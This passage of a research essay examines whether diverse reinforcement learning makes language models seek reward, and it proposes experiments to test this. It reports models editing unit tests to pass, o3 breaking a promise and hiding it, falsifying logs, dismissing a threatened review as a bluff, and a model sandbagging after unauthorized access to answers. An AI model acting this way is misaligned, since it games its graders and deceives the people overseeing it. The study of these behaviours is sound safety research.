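An algorithm that solved each level provided the exact best possible reward, but developers of realistic tasks wouldn't have such an algorithm. Without it, the adversary estimates the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. For example, if an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is two. The adversary then discards a level that would have been useful. This probably explains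 why the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it had to rely on estimates.

With enough distinguishing levels, the agent again pursued the intended object instead of the proxy, and again it couldn't have distinguished that object from reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that matter, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those levels. Regret-based training removes motives that don't match the reward, so such an error would turn it against the intended goal. If a faulty grader rewarded the mouse for going to the corner in some levels where the cheese was elsewhere, a mouse that went for the cheese would have high regret there. The adversary would supply more of those levels, and training would teach the mouse to do whatever the grader rewarded.

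### Earlier goals that persist

The coin and cheese agents each trained on a single mixture of levels. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained agents on one goal after another, which is closer to how companies train language models in stages. Their agents had to reach an object in a small maze. The twelve possible objects were combinations of three colors and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and copies of these then trained on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. Another 190 trained with an unrewarded object in some of their mazes.

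The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a color or shape that it had never seen as a goal. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first.

The agents chose quite consistently among unfamiliar objects, rather than wandering aimlessly as they might have if they had learned to pursue only one particular object. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favor in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

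Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color did. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, was the weakest. But this pattern doesn't hold for all small agents. In a maze experiment like the one Cotra cites, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent followed color instead of shape 89% of the time. Neither training set separated color from shape, so the agents' built-in tendencies and the details of the images determined which one they followed.

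Agents that trained on a second goal kept much of their attraction to features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and the agent learned to value the new feature less than it would have without the earlier training. The order of two such goals could therefore affect the agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its features, and the chance that an agent goes to the object rather than to nothing is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, 1/τ. If training runs to completion with no other object present, the update is

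new w = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here φ lists the object's features, w is a short list of hidden variables, and the matrix S determines how strongly each feature responds to training. If all features respond equally and independently, the object's color and shape each get half of whatever value is still missing. The calculation below uses a fixed level of 1 and starting values of zero:

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
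|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After the first stage, a red diamond is already worth 0.50 because it is red, so training only has to add another 0.50. Red and the diamond shape each gain 0.25, and the cross shape keeps its old value. A red cross is then worth 1.25 and a red diamond only 1.00, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it learned most recently.

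The fitted model implies that the shape gets about two-thirds of the value added by training on a red cross, and about 87% of the value added by training on a black one.

The full model uses only 57 parameters, shared across all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version using only the last goal reached 77.3%, and one using all the goals but not their order reached 87.1%, so order had a real but fairly small effect overall. When fitted only to one-stage agents, the model predicted the choices of two-stage agents with about half the error of a uniform guess. All of these results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

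In these experiments, agents kept their old proxies as they acquired new ones. Agents that had trained on more features pursued a wider range of objects afterward. This is expected when the added variety doesn't make the old proxy fail. For example, an agent in its second stage never loses reward for liking blue diamonds if its mazes contain none. A longer series of different goals could therefore produce an agent with many attractions and no general interest in reward. An agent that trains on all its tasks at once may behave differently, because it keeps returning to tasks where some of its attractions are useless or harmful.

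### Agents that receive reward as an input

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, developed an early version in which the agent's network receives its latest reward as input, along with its observation, its last action and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The network keeps its memory across several episodes of the same task, but the researchers erase it before the next task. Training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward over all the episodes of a task.

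The name refers to two levels of learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes the network's weights over many tasks. Within a single task, the network learns quickly through its memory alone. The slow process corresponds to natural selection and the fast one to learning within a lifetime.

A two-armed bandit shows why varied tasks make the agent use its reward input. In each task, the agent gets ten pulls, and one arm always gives a reward of 1 while the other gives nothing. If the left arm is the rewarding one in every task, the agent can learn to pull left and ignore its reward input, however many copies of the task it trains on. If the right arm is the rewarding one in half of the tasks, an agent that always pulls left averages 5, while one that tries the left arm once and switches if it gets nothing averages 9.5. Two kinds of task are enough, as long as no fixed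 choice of arm works in both and only the reward shows which task it is. If a colored light identified the rewarding arm, the agent could follow the light instead, which would give it a gated bundle and make its reward input unnecessary again.

Duan and colleagues used harder bandits, in which each arm paid with its own randomly chosen probability. They compared the trained network with methods that mathematicians had designed for such problems:

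| Pulls and arms | Random choice | Best designed method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network had learned to explore the arms and then concentrate on the ones that gave rewards, without anyone programming a rule for this. It fell behind on the largest problem. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate one of the best human-designed methods, it matched that method, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning rather than from limits on what the network could represent.

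They found a similar pattern in randomly generated tasks with ten situations and five actions in each. After 10 episodes, the network had earned a total reward of about 156, compared with 150 for the best alternative. But after 100 episodes it had fallen behind, with about 1,914 compared with 1,974.

Later work used far more varied tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as trained human players, and how well it adapted depended partly on the size and complexity of the pool of training tasks. According to the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger versions of AdA adapted better only when this pool was large enough, and they overfitted when it was small.

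The number of tasks therefore does matter for meta-learning, because an agent that can memorize a short list of tasks has no need to learn from reward. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied the shift from memorizing to learning in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, which learned from examples in its input rather than from reward. The shift came abruptly as they increased the variety of training tasks, and near the threshold a run could end up with either solution. They attribute the shift to the relative speeds at which different parts of the network learned, not to a shortage of memory. This explanation fits the race described in *Physics of RL* better than the argument that varied training makes a model run out of room for separate rules.

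*METTA* (2026) describes an agent that beat other methods by up to about 40 percentage points on unfamiliar families of tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. The agent's internal representations grouped tasks by family and placed the unfamiliar ones near related training tasks. It may therefore have adapted partly by recognizing what kind of task it faced and reusing a suitable strategy, with reward as only one of several clues.

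Even so, meta-reinforcement learning is the clearest case of varied tasks producing sensitivity to reward. In the bandit tasks, agents learned a general strategy of finding whichever arm gives reward, instead of the proxy "pull this arm". If coins stopped giving reward and something else started to, a trained CoinRun agent would keep collecting coins unless further training changed its weights, because it has no way to detect the change. An RL² agent that had trained on tasks with different rewarded objects could detect the missing reward and try something else.

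The RL² agent responds to a number in its input that always matched the true reward during training. If someone gave the agent a false number, it would probably follow it, since a bandit offers no other evidence about which arm is better. The agent's behavior is closer to pursuing reward than anything the coin and cheese agents learned, but the experiments don't show whether it treats the number as a goal or only as evidence about what to do next.

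Duan and colleagues gave their agent the true target as an immediate signal after every action, and with varied tasks it learned to use that signal. Language models usually get no such signal, which limits what the result implies for them. Animals also get no immediate signal of their inclusive fitness, so an unstable environment alone couldn't teach them to use one.

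## Does broad reinforcement learning make language models seek reward?

Reward-seeking is harder to test for in a language model than in a small agent, where researchers can move a coin and watch where the agent goes. The answer that earns a language model reward is usually also the one the user wanted, so good behavior in training could come from seeking reward or from trying to do what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues separate the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the model then does what it thinks the grader likes, against the known wishes of users or developers, that is evidence of reward-seeking.

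### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest way to change a model's beliefs, but capable models often suspect a test. In one transcript from the paper, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, a model treated the stated grader preference as a trap. The experiment also required models to believe odd claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership has a firm policy on quotation marks.

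Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that all treat some claim as true. Language models learn most of their facts by predicting text, so they may learn the claim the same way. Another model wrote about 4,600 documents for each claim, including a screencast script, a company style guide and the transcript of a staff meeting. The documents described what the grader or another party preferred. They did not describe how AI models behave, because the model being trained might then copy that behavior.

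Most of the claims were about three choices in Python programming that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a loop or a comprehension (a compact expression), whether to use single or double quotes, and whether a program should catch its errors or stop when one occurs.

An early version of the test described only one party's preference at a time, and it didn't work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like comprehensions might use them because it assumes users like them too.

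The final version puts two parties in conflict. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (first copy's rate of comprehensions) − (second copy's rate of comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is negative if the model follows users instead, and zero if it follows neither. If the documents make comprehensions more noticeable in general, both rates rise and the gap changes little.

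The researchers averaged over many tasks in log-odds instead of percentage points, because a habit that is already nearly universal can't grow much. A rise from 50% to 60% counts the same in log-odds as a rise from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and training moved it toward users without fully reversing this. The gap therefore seems more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for determining whom it favors overall.

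### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They came from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. Four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law) make six pairs. Each pair had three style choices and two opposite sets of beliefs, so the researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved temptations such as falsifying a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

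The average gap in the grader's favor rose from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairs that included the grader. In the other three pairs, such as users against leadership, the average gap changed comparatively little. So o3 wasn't just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

The pairs without a grader don't rule out the possibility that later checkpoints simply recalled the documents better. If the early checkpoint already favored the grader slightly and had no preference among the other parties, better recall would widen the grader gaps and leave the others near zero, as observed. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with others such as longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

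The rise was also uneven. It was clear on the short Python tasks and on a set called Broken Promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other sets that the researchers analyzed in detail. One of those two, Agentic Coding, uses programming exercises from a public benchmark and is probably the closest to everyday programming work. Weak recall may partly explain the smaller rises. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that models could often answer direct questions about what the grader favored but never recalled it while working on a difficult task. If so, the test understates reward-seeking on such tasks.

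Broken Promises also allowed the researchers to test honesty. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model can't finish its task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

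| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it usually kept its promise, so it sided with the grader in this condition too. In one selected transcript from the opposite condition, the model recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure, but reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then broke its promise without telling the supervisor.

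Before it learned any of these claims, the late checkpoint broke its promise in roughly 87% of attempts. Learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behavior, perhaps because it had already assumed this. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common. The researchers suspect this is because the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

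These results are good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to its beliefs about graders as reinforcement learning continued. But they come from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the researchers tested finetuned copies rather than the checkpoints themselves. Finetuning can have unexpected effects. For example, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, that a high benchmark score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model sometimes concluded that they had already removed them, and did badly because it thought it wasn't smart enough.

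### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research had separately trained two models on coding tasks where the grader checked only whether unit tests passed. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues ran their test on these models and on the originals. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favor for comprehensions against loops on short Python tasks:

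| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi, which fits the difference between the two rows. The documents may also have suited Kimi less because they were about OpenAI's graders and leadership. On Broken Promises, Kimi's gaps were small or negative and very uncertain.

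A simple habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model adapt its coding style to the grader's preference. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the tests didn't check for comprehensions. What the models learned from one way of satisfying a grader apparently carried over to another, and the argument for reward-seeking depends on such transfer.

The same result counts against the idea that reward-seeking requires diverse environments. Redwood's training was narrow, with one broad kind of task and one kind of flawed grader, yet it raised the gap for gpt-oss-120b by 53 points. The flaw in the grader may have mattered more than variety would have. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that whenever a model sees a conflict between what earns reward and what its developers intended, and correctly judges what will be rewarded, training strengthens its tendency to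 put reward first. A model that is rewarded for editing tests is repeatedly in this situation.

Diversity could still determine how far the habit spreads. These models were both trained and tested on coding tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that learned to cheat on unit tests would also try to please graders when it gives medical advice or plays a game.

### What models write about graders

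Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes mentions graders directly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked such reasoning through part of o3's capabilities training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the story a task presents, by analogy with tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game. For example, a model playing a factory inspector might reason about whether a hidden program will check its report for certain keywords.

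Metagaming became more common in alignment tests, difficult engineering tasks and games. In a narrower kind of metagaming, the model writes that it is probably in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of alignment tests, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The model never wrote this in the engineering tasks. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model writing more.

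This breadth looks more like a general habit than a separate trick for each task, but the habit depended on incentives. In one test, the model learned that a score *above* a certain threshold would prevent its release, and it reasoned more and more about being evaluated during training. When a score *below* the threshold would prevent release instead, this reasoning did not increase. The model seems to have thought about the evaluation mostly when doing well on the questions conflicted with being released.

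*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might reason about its grader and then ignore or even oppose it. In one of the alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, the model reasoned about a growing range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of bad behavior showed no significant net change. They also found that successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training tasks during this period. If so, o3's increased reasoning about graders probably didn't come from frequent reward hacking, as it did in Redwood's models, and the variety of o3's tasks remains one possible cause.

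Some of the behavior also doesn't show up in written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite findings about Anthropic's models. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, a monitor of its internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers used a similar method to locate a representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behavior and reduced the reward it earned.

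The result for Fable 5 suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model score well, rather than just accompanying good attempts. This isn't certain, because interfering with a model's internal activity can also make it perform worse in general.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests whether a model obeys a request for an odd or even number when a separate field hints that the opposite will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the version OpenAI released.

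The late checkpoint followed the hint when the field was labeled as a reward, and increasingly when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. It also decoded and followed a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In one case, it reasoned that the threatened review was a bluff.

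One commenter took this openness as a sign that the model wanted reward in the current episode, since a schemer would avoid revealing itself over something so trivial. The author replied that a schemer could reasonably expect to get away with it, because developers rarely respond to such behavior with heavy retraining. The model seeks reward under both interpretations, but for different reasons. Seeking reward was also easier here than in ordinary tasks, where a model has to guess what the grader wants without seeing a reward field.

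OpenAI's later safety training had very different effects on metagaming from one test to another:

| Test | Before safety training | In the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify safety logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Report on an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Answer questions when a high score prevents release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the first test, the share of attempts with falsified logs also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned what the grader wanted in that situation and stopped writing about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on how to distinguish these two possibilities. Explicit metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's responses in one sample and 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent in another.

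### A replication that found no effect

In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the contrastive test on Olmo 3 during an AI safety course called ARENA. Olmo 3 suits the test because the research institute Ai2 published checkpoints of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji found no comparable increase in sensitivity to the grader.

All four o3 checkpoints came from within the reinforcement learning run. The two Olmo checkpoints come from before and after it, so comparing them covers a period that the o3 experiment left out. If reinforcement learning quickly gave every model some tendency to please its grader, the Olmo comparison should have had a good chance of showing it.

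But the two cases differ in several ways that could matter, including model size. The Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math*. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but o3 is probably much larger than either. A larger model has probably learned more about how companies train AI, including what graders are and what they might reward.

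OpenAI hasn't published the length of o3's training run or a list of its tasks. Olmo's published reinforcement learning data includes math, coding and instruction following, but its training was probably much shorter and less varied than o3's. If reward-seeking grows slowly at first, a short run could end before any increase is large enough to measure.

The test may also have been less sensitive on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could simply mean that the setup didn't suit it. Even after Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat by editing test files, its average gap was only 15 points. Olmo might show a smaller gap than that even if it had become more reward-seeking.

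The Olmo result therefore counts against the claim that reinforcement learning on several kinds of task always produces a measurable increase in reward-seeking. It doesn't show that Olmo is indifferent to reward, because the result could look the same if Olmo failed to recall the grader's preference while working. There would be stronger evidence of indifference if Olmo mentioned the preference in its reasoning and then didn't follow it.

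Another study, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, did find that reinforcement learning changed Olmo in a related way. It compares the 32-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. Both learned from the same data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 wrote roughly twice as often that it was being evaluated. Recognizing an evaluation doesn't require any desire to please the evaluator, so this finding is compatible with the null result.

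Olmo's evaluation awareness was about 1% during the initial training on text and rose substantially when the model learned to imitate example responses. It then fell sharply when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, and rose again during reinforcement learning. If reward-seeking follows a similar path, the stages just before reinforcement learning could make it rare when it starts competing with other skills. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking would then need more environments, or more transfer between them, to outcompete those skills.

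### Other traits can spread too

Traits other than reward-seeking could also spread across many settings. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh et al., 2026) describes training in traits such as truthfulness. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that this training improved performance on several separate alignment benchmarks.

Samyani and Jozdien then reproduced the main results with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. They used 100 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 attempts in total. The model improved on the rewarded traits in subjects it hadn't trained on, and on other alignment benchmarks. It also became more resistant to prompts telling it to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker in two other models. The researchers suspect that their synthetic training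 data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

These experiments show that a trait can spread well beyond the situations in which it earned reward, which supports one part of the argument that broad training produces reward-seeking. They give less support to the idea that reward-seeking is the trait most likely to emerge, because truthfulness can spread in the same way when graders consistently reward it. Diverse training may amplify whatever traits the graders all reward, including those that developers chose deliberately.

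A less encouraging interpretation is that the model seeks reward and learned from the same training that graders now reward truthfulness. Such a model would also do better on anything that looked like an alignment benchmark. Better behavior in new subjects doesn't distinguish this from real truthfulness, since the model could expect a similar grader there. The contrastive test could help by giving the model documents in which graders no longer reward truthfulness.

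### More training or more varied training?

The hypothesis is about diversity, but none of these comparisons changes diversity alone:

| Comparison | What differed | Variety of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late o3 | Amount of reinforcement learning | Not separated from the amount of training |
| Original and cheating gpt-oss-120b | Training on coding tasks with tests the model could edit | Narrow |
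| Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning | Whether the model had this training | Several kinds of task |
| Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 | About three more weeks of reinforcement learning | The same data |
| gpt-oss-20b before and after trait training | Whether the model had practiced the rewarded traits | Many situations, but no comparison with fewer |

The late o3 checkpoint had probably encountered more tasks than the early one, but it had also spent longer on reinforcement learning and become more capable. Any of these differences could increase reward-seeking, since a more capable model predicts its graders better and longer training gives a rare behavior more time to become frequent.

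The comparison between the two Olmo versions shows that longer training is a realistic alternative to diversity as an explanation. Three more weeks of training on the same data, with no new kinds of task, roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being evaluated. If sensitivity to graders increases with training in the same way, diversity isn't needed to explain o3's rising gap.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to train models with the same amount of computing power but on different numbers of environments. Apollo Research's framework, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, could then help explain any difference between the models. The o3 results could be explained by varied training favoring reward-seeking, but also by continued training on a fixed set of tasks, if o3 slowly became better at guessing how its work would be scored.

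## What evidence would settle the question?

Existing training runs, such as o3's, are a poor way to test the diversity hypothesis. *Physics of RL* calls analyzing them hopelessly difficult because nobody could closely study each assumption of a mathematical model. Instead, it proposes small experiments in which researchers measure or set the important quantities.

### From one environment to many

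The proposal starts with environments where thinking about the grader earns extra reward. Researchers can create this skill gap by finetuning the model or adjusting the environments. They then finetune the model on examples of such thinking, so that it starts out common enough to spread within a practical amount of training. In the earlier toy-model example, such thinking needs at least 180 units of training to reach half of all attempts if it starts at 1%, but only about 22 if it starts at 10%.

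Next, the researchers train a separate copy of the model in each environment alone. They check whether reward-seeking follows an S-shaped curve and whether a larger skill gap makes it spread faster. They also measure how much reward-seeking and local skill carry over to environments where the copy never trained. After these tests, they train on groups of environments. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should be able to start out rarer and still take over when the group is larger.

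The single-environment runs need few resources and could cast doubt on the toy model. In the earlier example with an initial share of 1%, no number of environments is enough if more than about 4% of each improvement in local skill carries over. If real tasks share much more skill than that, adding environments probably won't help reward-seeking in the way the toy model describes.

These runs could also show how much rarity slows a habit's growth. In the toy model, with the same skill gap, the habit's log-odds grow about nine times as fast when it appears in 10% of attempts as when it appears in 1%. In standard replicator dynamics, they grow equally fast at both frequencies.

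It seems feasible to forecast how fast a behavior will spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator-type equation, in which a behavior spreads according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above that of the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation's predictions for 318 runs correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in reward. Given measurements taken before reinforcement learning, it also predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Before training, researchers testing the diversity hypothesis could publish a similar forecast for reward-seeking.

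### One experiment in detail

Suppose that every task ends with a choice among four options, such as four bug fixes or four replies to a customer. Every task also contains the same four cues: a colleague's suggestion, an earlier draft, a popularity count and a "recommended" tag. Each cue points to one of the options, and a habit of following it is a local proxy. The hints in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues worked in much the same way, with an accuracy that the researchers could set. This experiment would vary three things independently:

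| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of environments | 4, 32 or 256 |
| Similarity | All programming tasks, or tasks from many kinds of work |
| Separation of proxy from reward | One cue is right 90% of the time everywhere, or each cue is right 90% of the time in a quarter of the environments and 25% of the time in the rest |

When the environments separate proxy from reward, a model that follows one cue everywhere averages only (0.9 + 3 × 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.41, but a model that switches among all four cues depending on the environment still averages 0.9.

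The graders also need to make mistakes, or reward-seeking could never earn more than the intended goal. Suppose each grader rewards a wrong option in 5% of tasks, and the materials contain a clue to the error, such as a faulty scoring script or a reviewer's email. At best, a model with the intended goal then earns 0.95 and a reward-seeker earns 1. The same few kinds of error should appear in every condition. Otherwise the variety of errors would grow with the number of environments, and nobody could tell which had mattered.

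Each run gets 51,200 attempts, the number Samyani and Jozdien used. That is 12,800 attempts per environment with 4 environments, 1,600 with 32 and 200 with 256. The researchers choose tasks that the starting model gets right equally often in every condition. All runs start from the same model and use the same computing power, as in the comparison OpenAI made to test its training in beneficial traits.

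A model that trains in 256 environments practices each one less, so it may still be bad at them, and reward-seeking could then improve its performance more. This is partly the mechanism under test. But the researchers should also compare models that earn equal reward, to find out whether variety does more than slow the learning of local skills.

The experiment needs many runs because the outcome may be close to all-or-nothing, as it was with the 50% accurate hints in the arithmetic experiment. Suppose reward-seeking takes over in a third of runs with few environments and in two-thirds of runs with many. With three runs of each kind, chance could easily hide the difference. With 20 of each, the difference would be a little over twice its standard error. Ten runs for each of the 12 combinations of settings, 120 in total, would provide 20 of each kind in the settings where the proxy and reward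 diverge.

Two additions would test the argument about gating. The first labels every task with its environment, which makes the right cue easy to choose. If reward-seeking spreads only without labels, its advantage comes from the difficulty of telling environments apart. The second uses 64 different cues across 256 environments instead of four. If reward-seeking spreads with 64 cues but not with four, its spread depends on the number of proxies, not on the number of environments alone.

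The effect of similarity is harder to predict. Programming tasks probably share more local skill, which would hinder reward-seeking, but they are also easier to confuse with one another, which would make a gated bundle less reliable and help reward-seeking. Measuring transfer in the single-environment runs would help separate these two effects.

### What each view predicts

After training, the researchers test each model on an unfamiliar kind of work, such as planning deliveries. The model chooses between an option that matches a familiar cue, one that the user asked for, and one that the grader prefers. A single choice proves little, since a model could pick the grader's option because it misread the request. The researchers should change one thing at a time and see whether the model's choice changes with it. They can change the model's beliefs about the grader with invented documents, as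 in the contrastive test.

| Change | General reward-seeking | Gated bundle | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers a different option | Choice changes | No change | No change |
| The task looks like a different training environment | No change | Model follows that environment's cue | No change |
| The user wants a different option | No change if the grader's preference stays the same | No change | Choice changes |
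| More training environments, same total attempts | Grader's preference matters more | Model keeps switching cues | User's request stays decisive |

The last row is the one that tests the diversity hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the effect of the grader's preference should grow with the number of environments, mainly where the reliable cue differs between them. If it grew just as much where one cue worked everywhere, the failure of proxies would not explain the growth. If it were the same with 4 and 256 environments but rose during every run, the amount of training would explain the rise better than its variety.

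*RL creates split personas* offers a version of the gated bundle in which a model acquires separate personas for different contexts, instead of one persona that works out what each grader rewards. It leaves open which picture is better and allows that both may be right. Backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt switches on hidden behavior, look more like separate personas. If the model in the proposed experiment has separate personas, its programming persona should appear whenever a task looks like programming, even if the model has learned that this grader rewards something else.

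The table also needs a follow-up for the other fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes, such as models that seek influence after release. The researchers could add documents stating that developers will discard any model that scores highly on a certain kind of task. A pure reward-seeker should still try to score well, while an influence-seeker should not.

### Obstacles

Højmark and colleagues stress that a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal can behave identically throughout training. The deliberate grading errors solve part of this problem, because they let a reward-seeker earn more than a model with the intended goal. They do not show which motive a particular model acquired, so the tests with changed beliefs are still needed. Researchers could also suppress the model's internal representation of the grader and see whether its choices change.

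Models that recognize a test can spoil it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A low score is therefore not good evidence that a model is indifferent to its grader. The contrastive test makes the conflict harder to spot, and a model is less likely to suspect an ethics test when the scenario involves trivial choices of coding style than when it involves a broken promise.

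A model's behavior may also depend on who it thinks is judging it. Puria (2026) suggests in *Puria's Shortform* that models tend to follow automated graders to the letter but try somewhat harder to understand what people mean. Each test should therefore have three versions, with an automated grader, a human reviewer and no apparent grader. A model that pursues the grader's preference only in the automated version isn't a general reward-seeker. Context also matters for inoculation prompting, which developers use to tie reward hacking to following instructions. Puria warns that it might instead strengthen reward-seeking and confine it to certain contexts.

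A more basic difficulty is that the results may depend on the starting model. Under what Anthropic calls the persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and the assistant is one of them. Some of those characters may already care about grades. If all 120 runs start from one model, the experiment could mostly measure tendencies that model already had. Repeating a smaller version with several starting models would help.

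Critics could say that by finetuning the model to make reward-seeking more common, the researchers planted what they later found. A good control would make another general habit, such as checking one's own work, equally common at the start. If both habits spread equally well in varied training, the result would support the claim that variety favors habits that work everywhere, but it wouldn't show that variety favors reward-seeking in particular. The researchers should also vary how common reward-seeking is at the start and estimate what would happen at its natural level.

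That estimate has limits. With 512 attempts per update, a habit at 1% appears about five times in each update, but one at 0.01% only about once in 20 updates. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* gives some reason for optimism about the middle of this range. In all six training setups it compared, when habit and evidence conflicted, decisions moved toward the better choice rather than the more familiar one. This didn't happen when the better choice was too rare in the examples the models had learned from.

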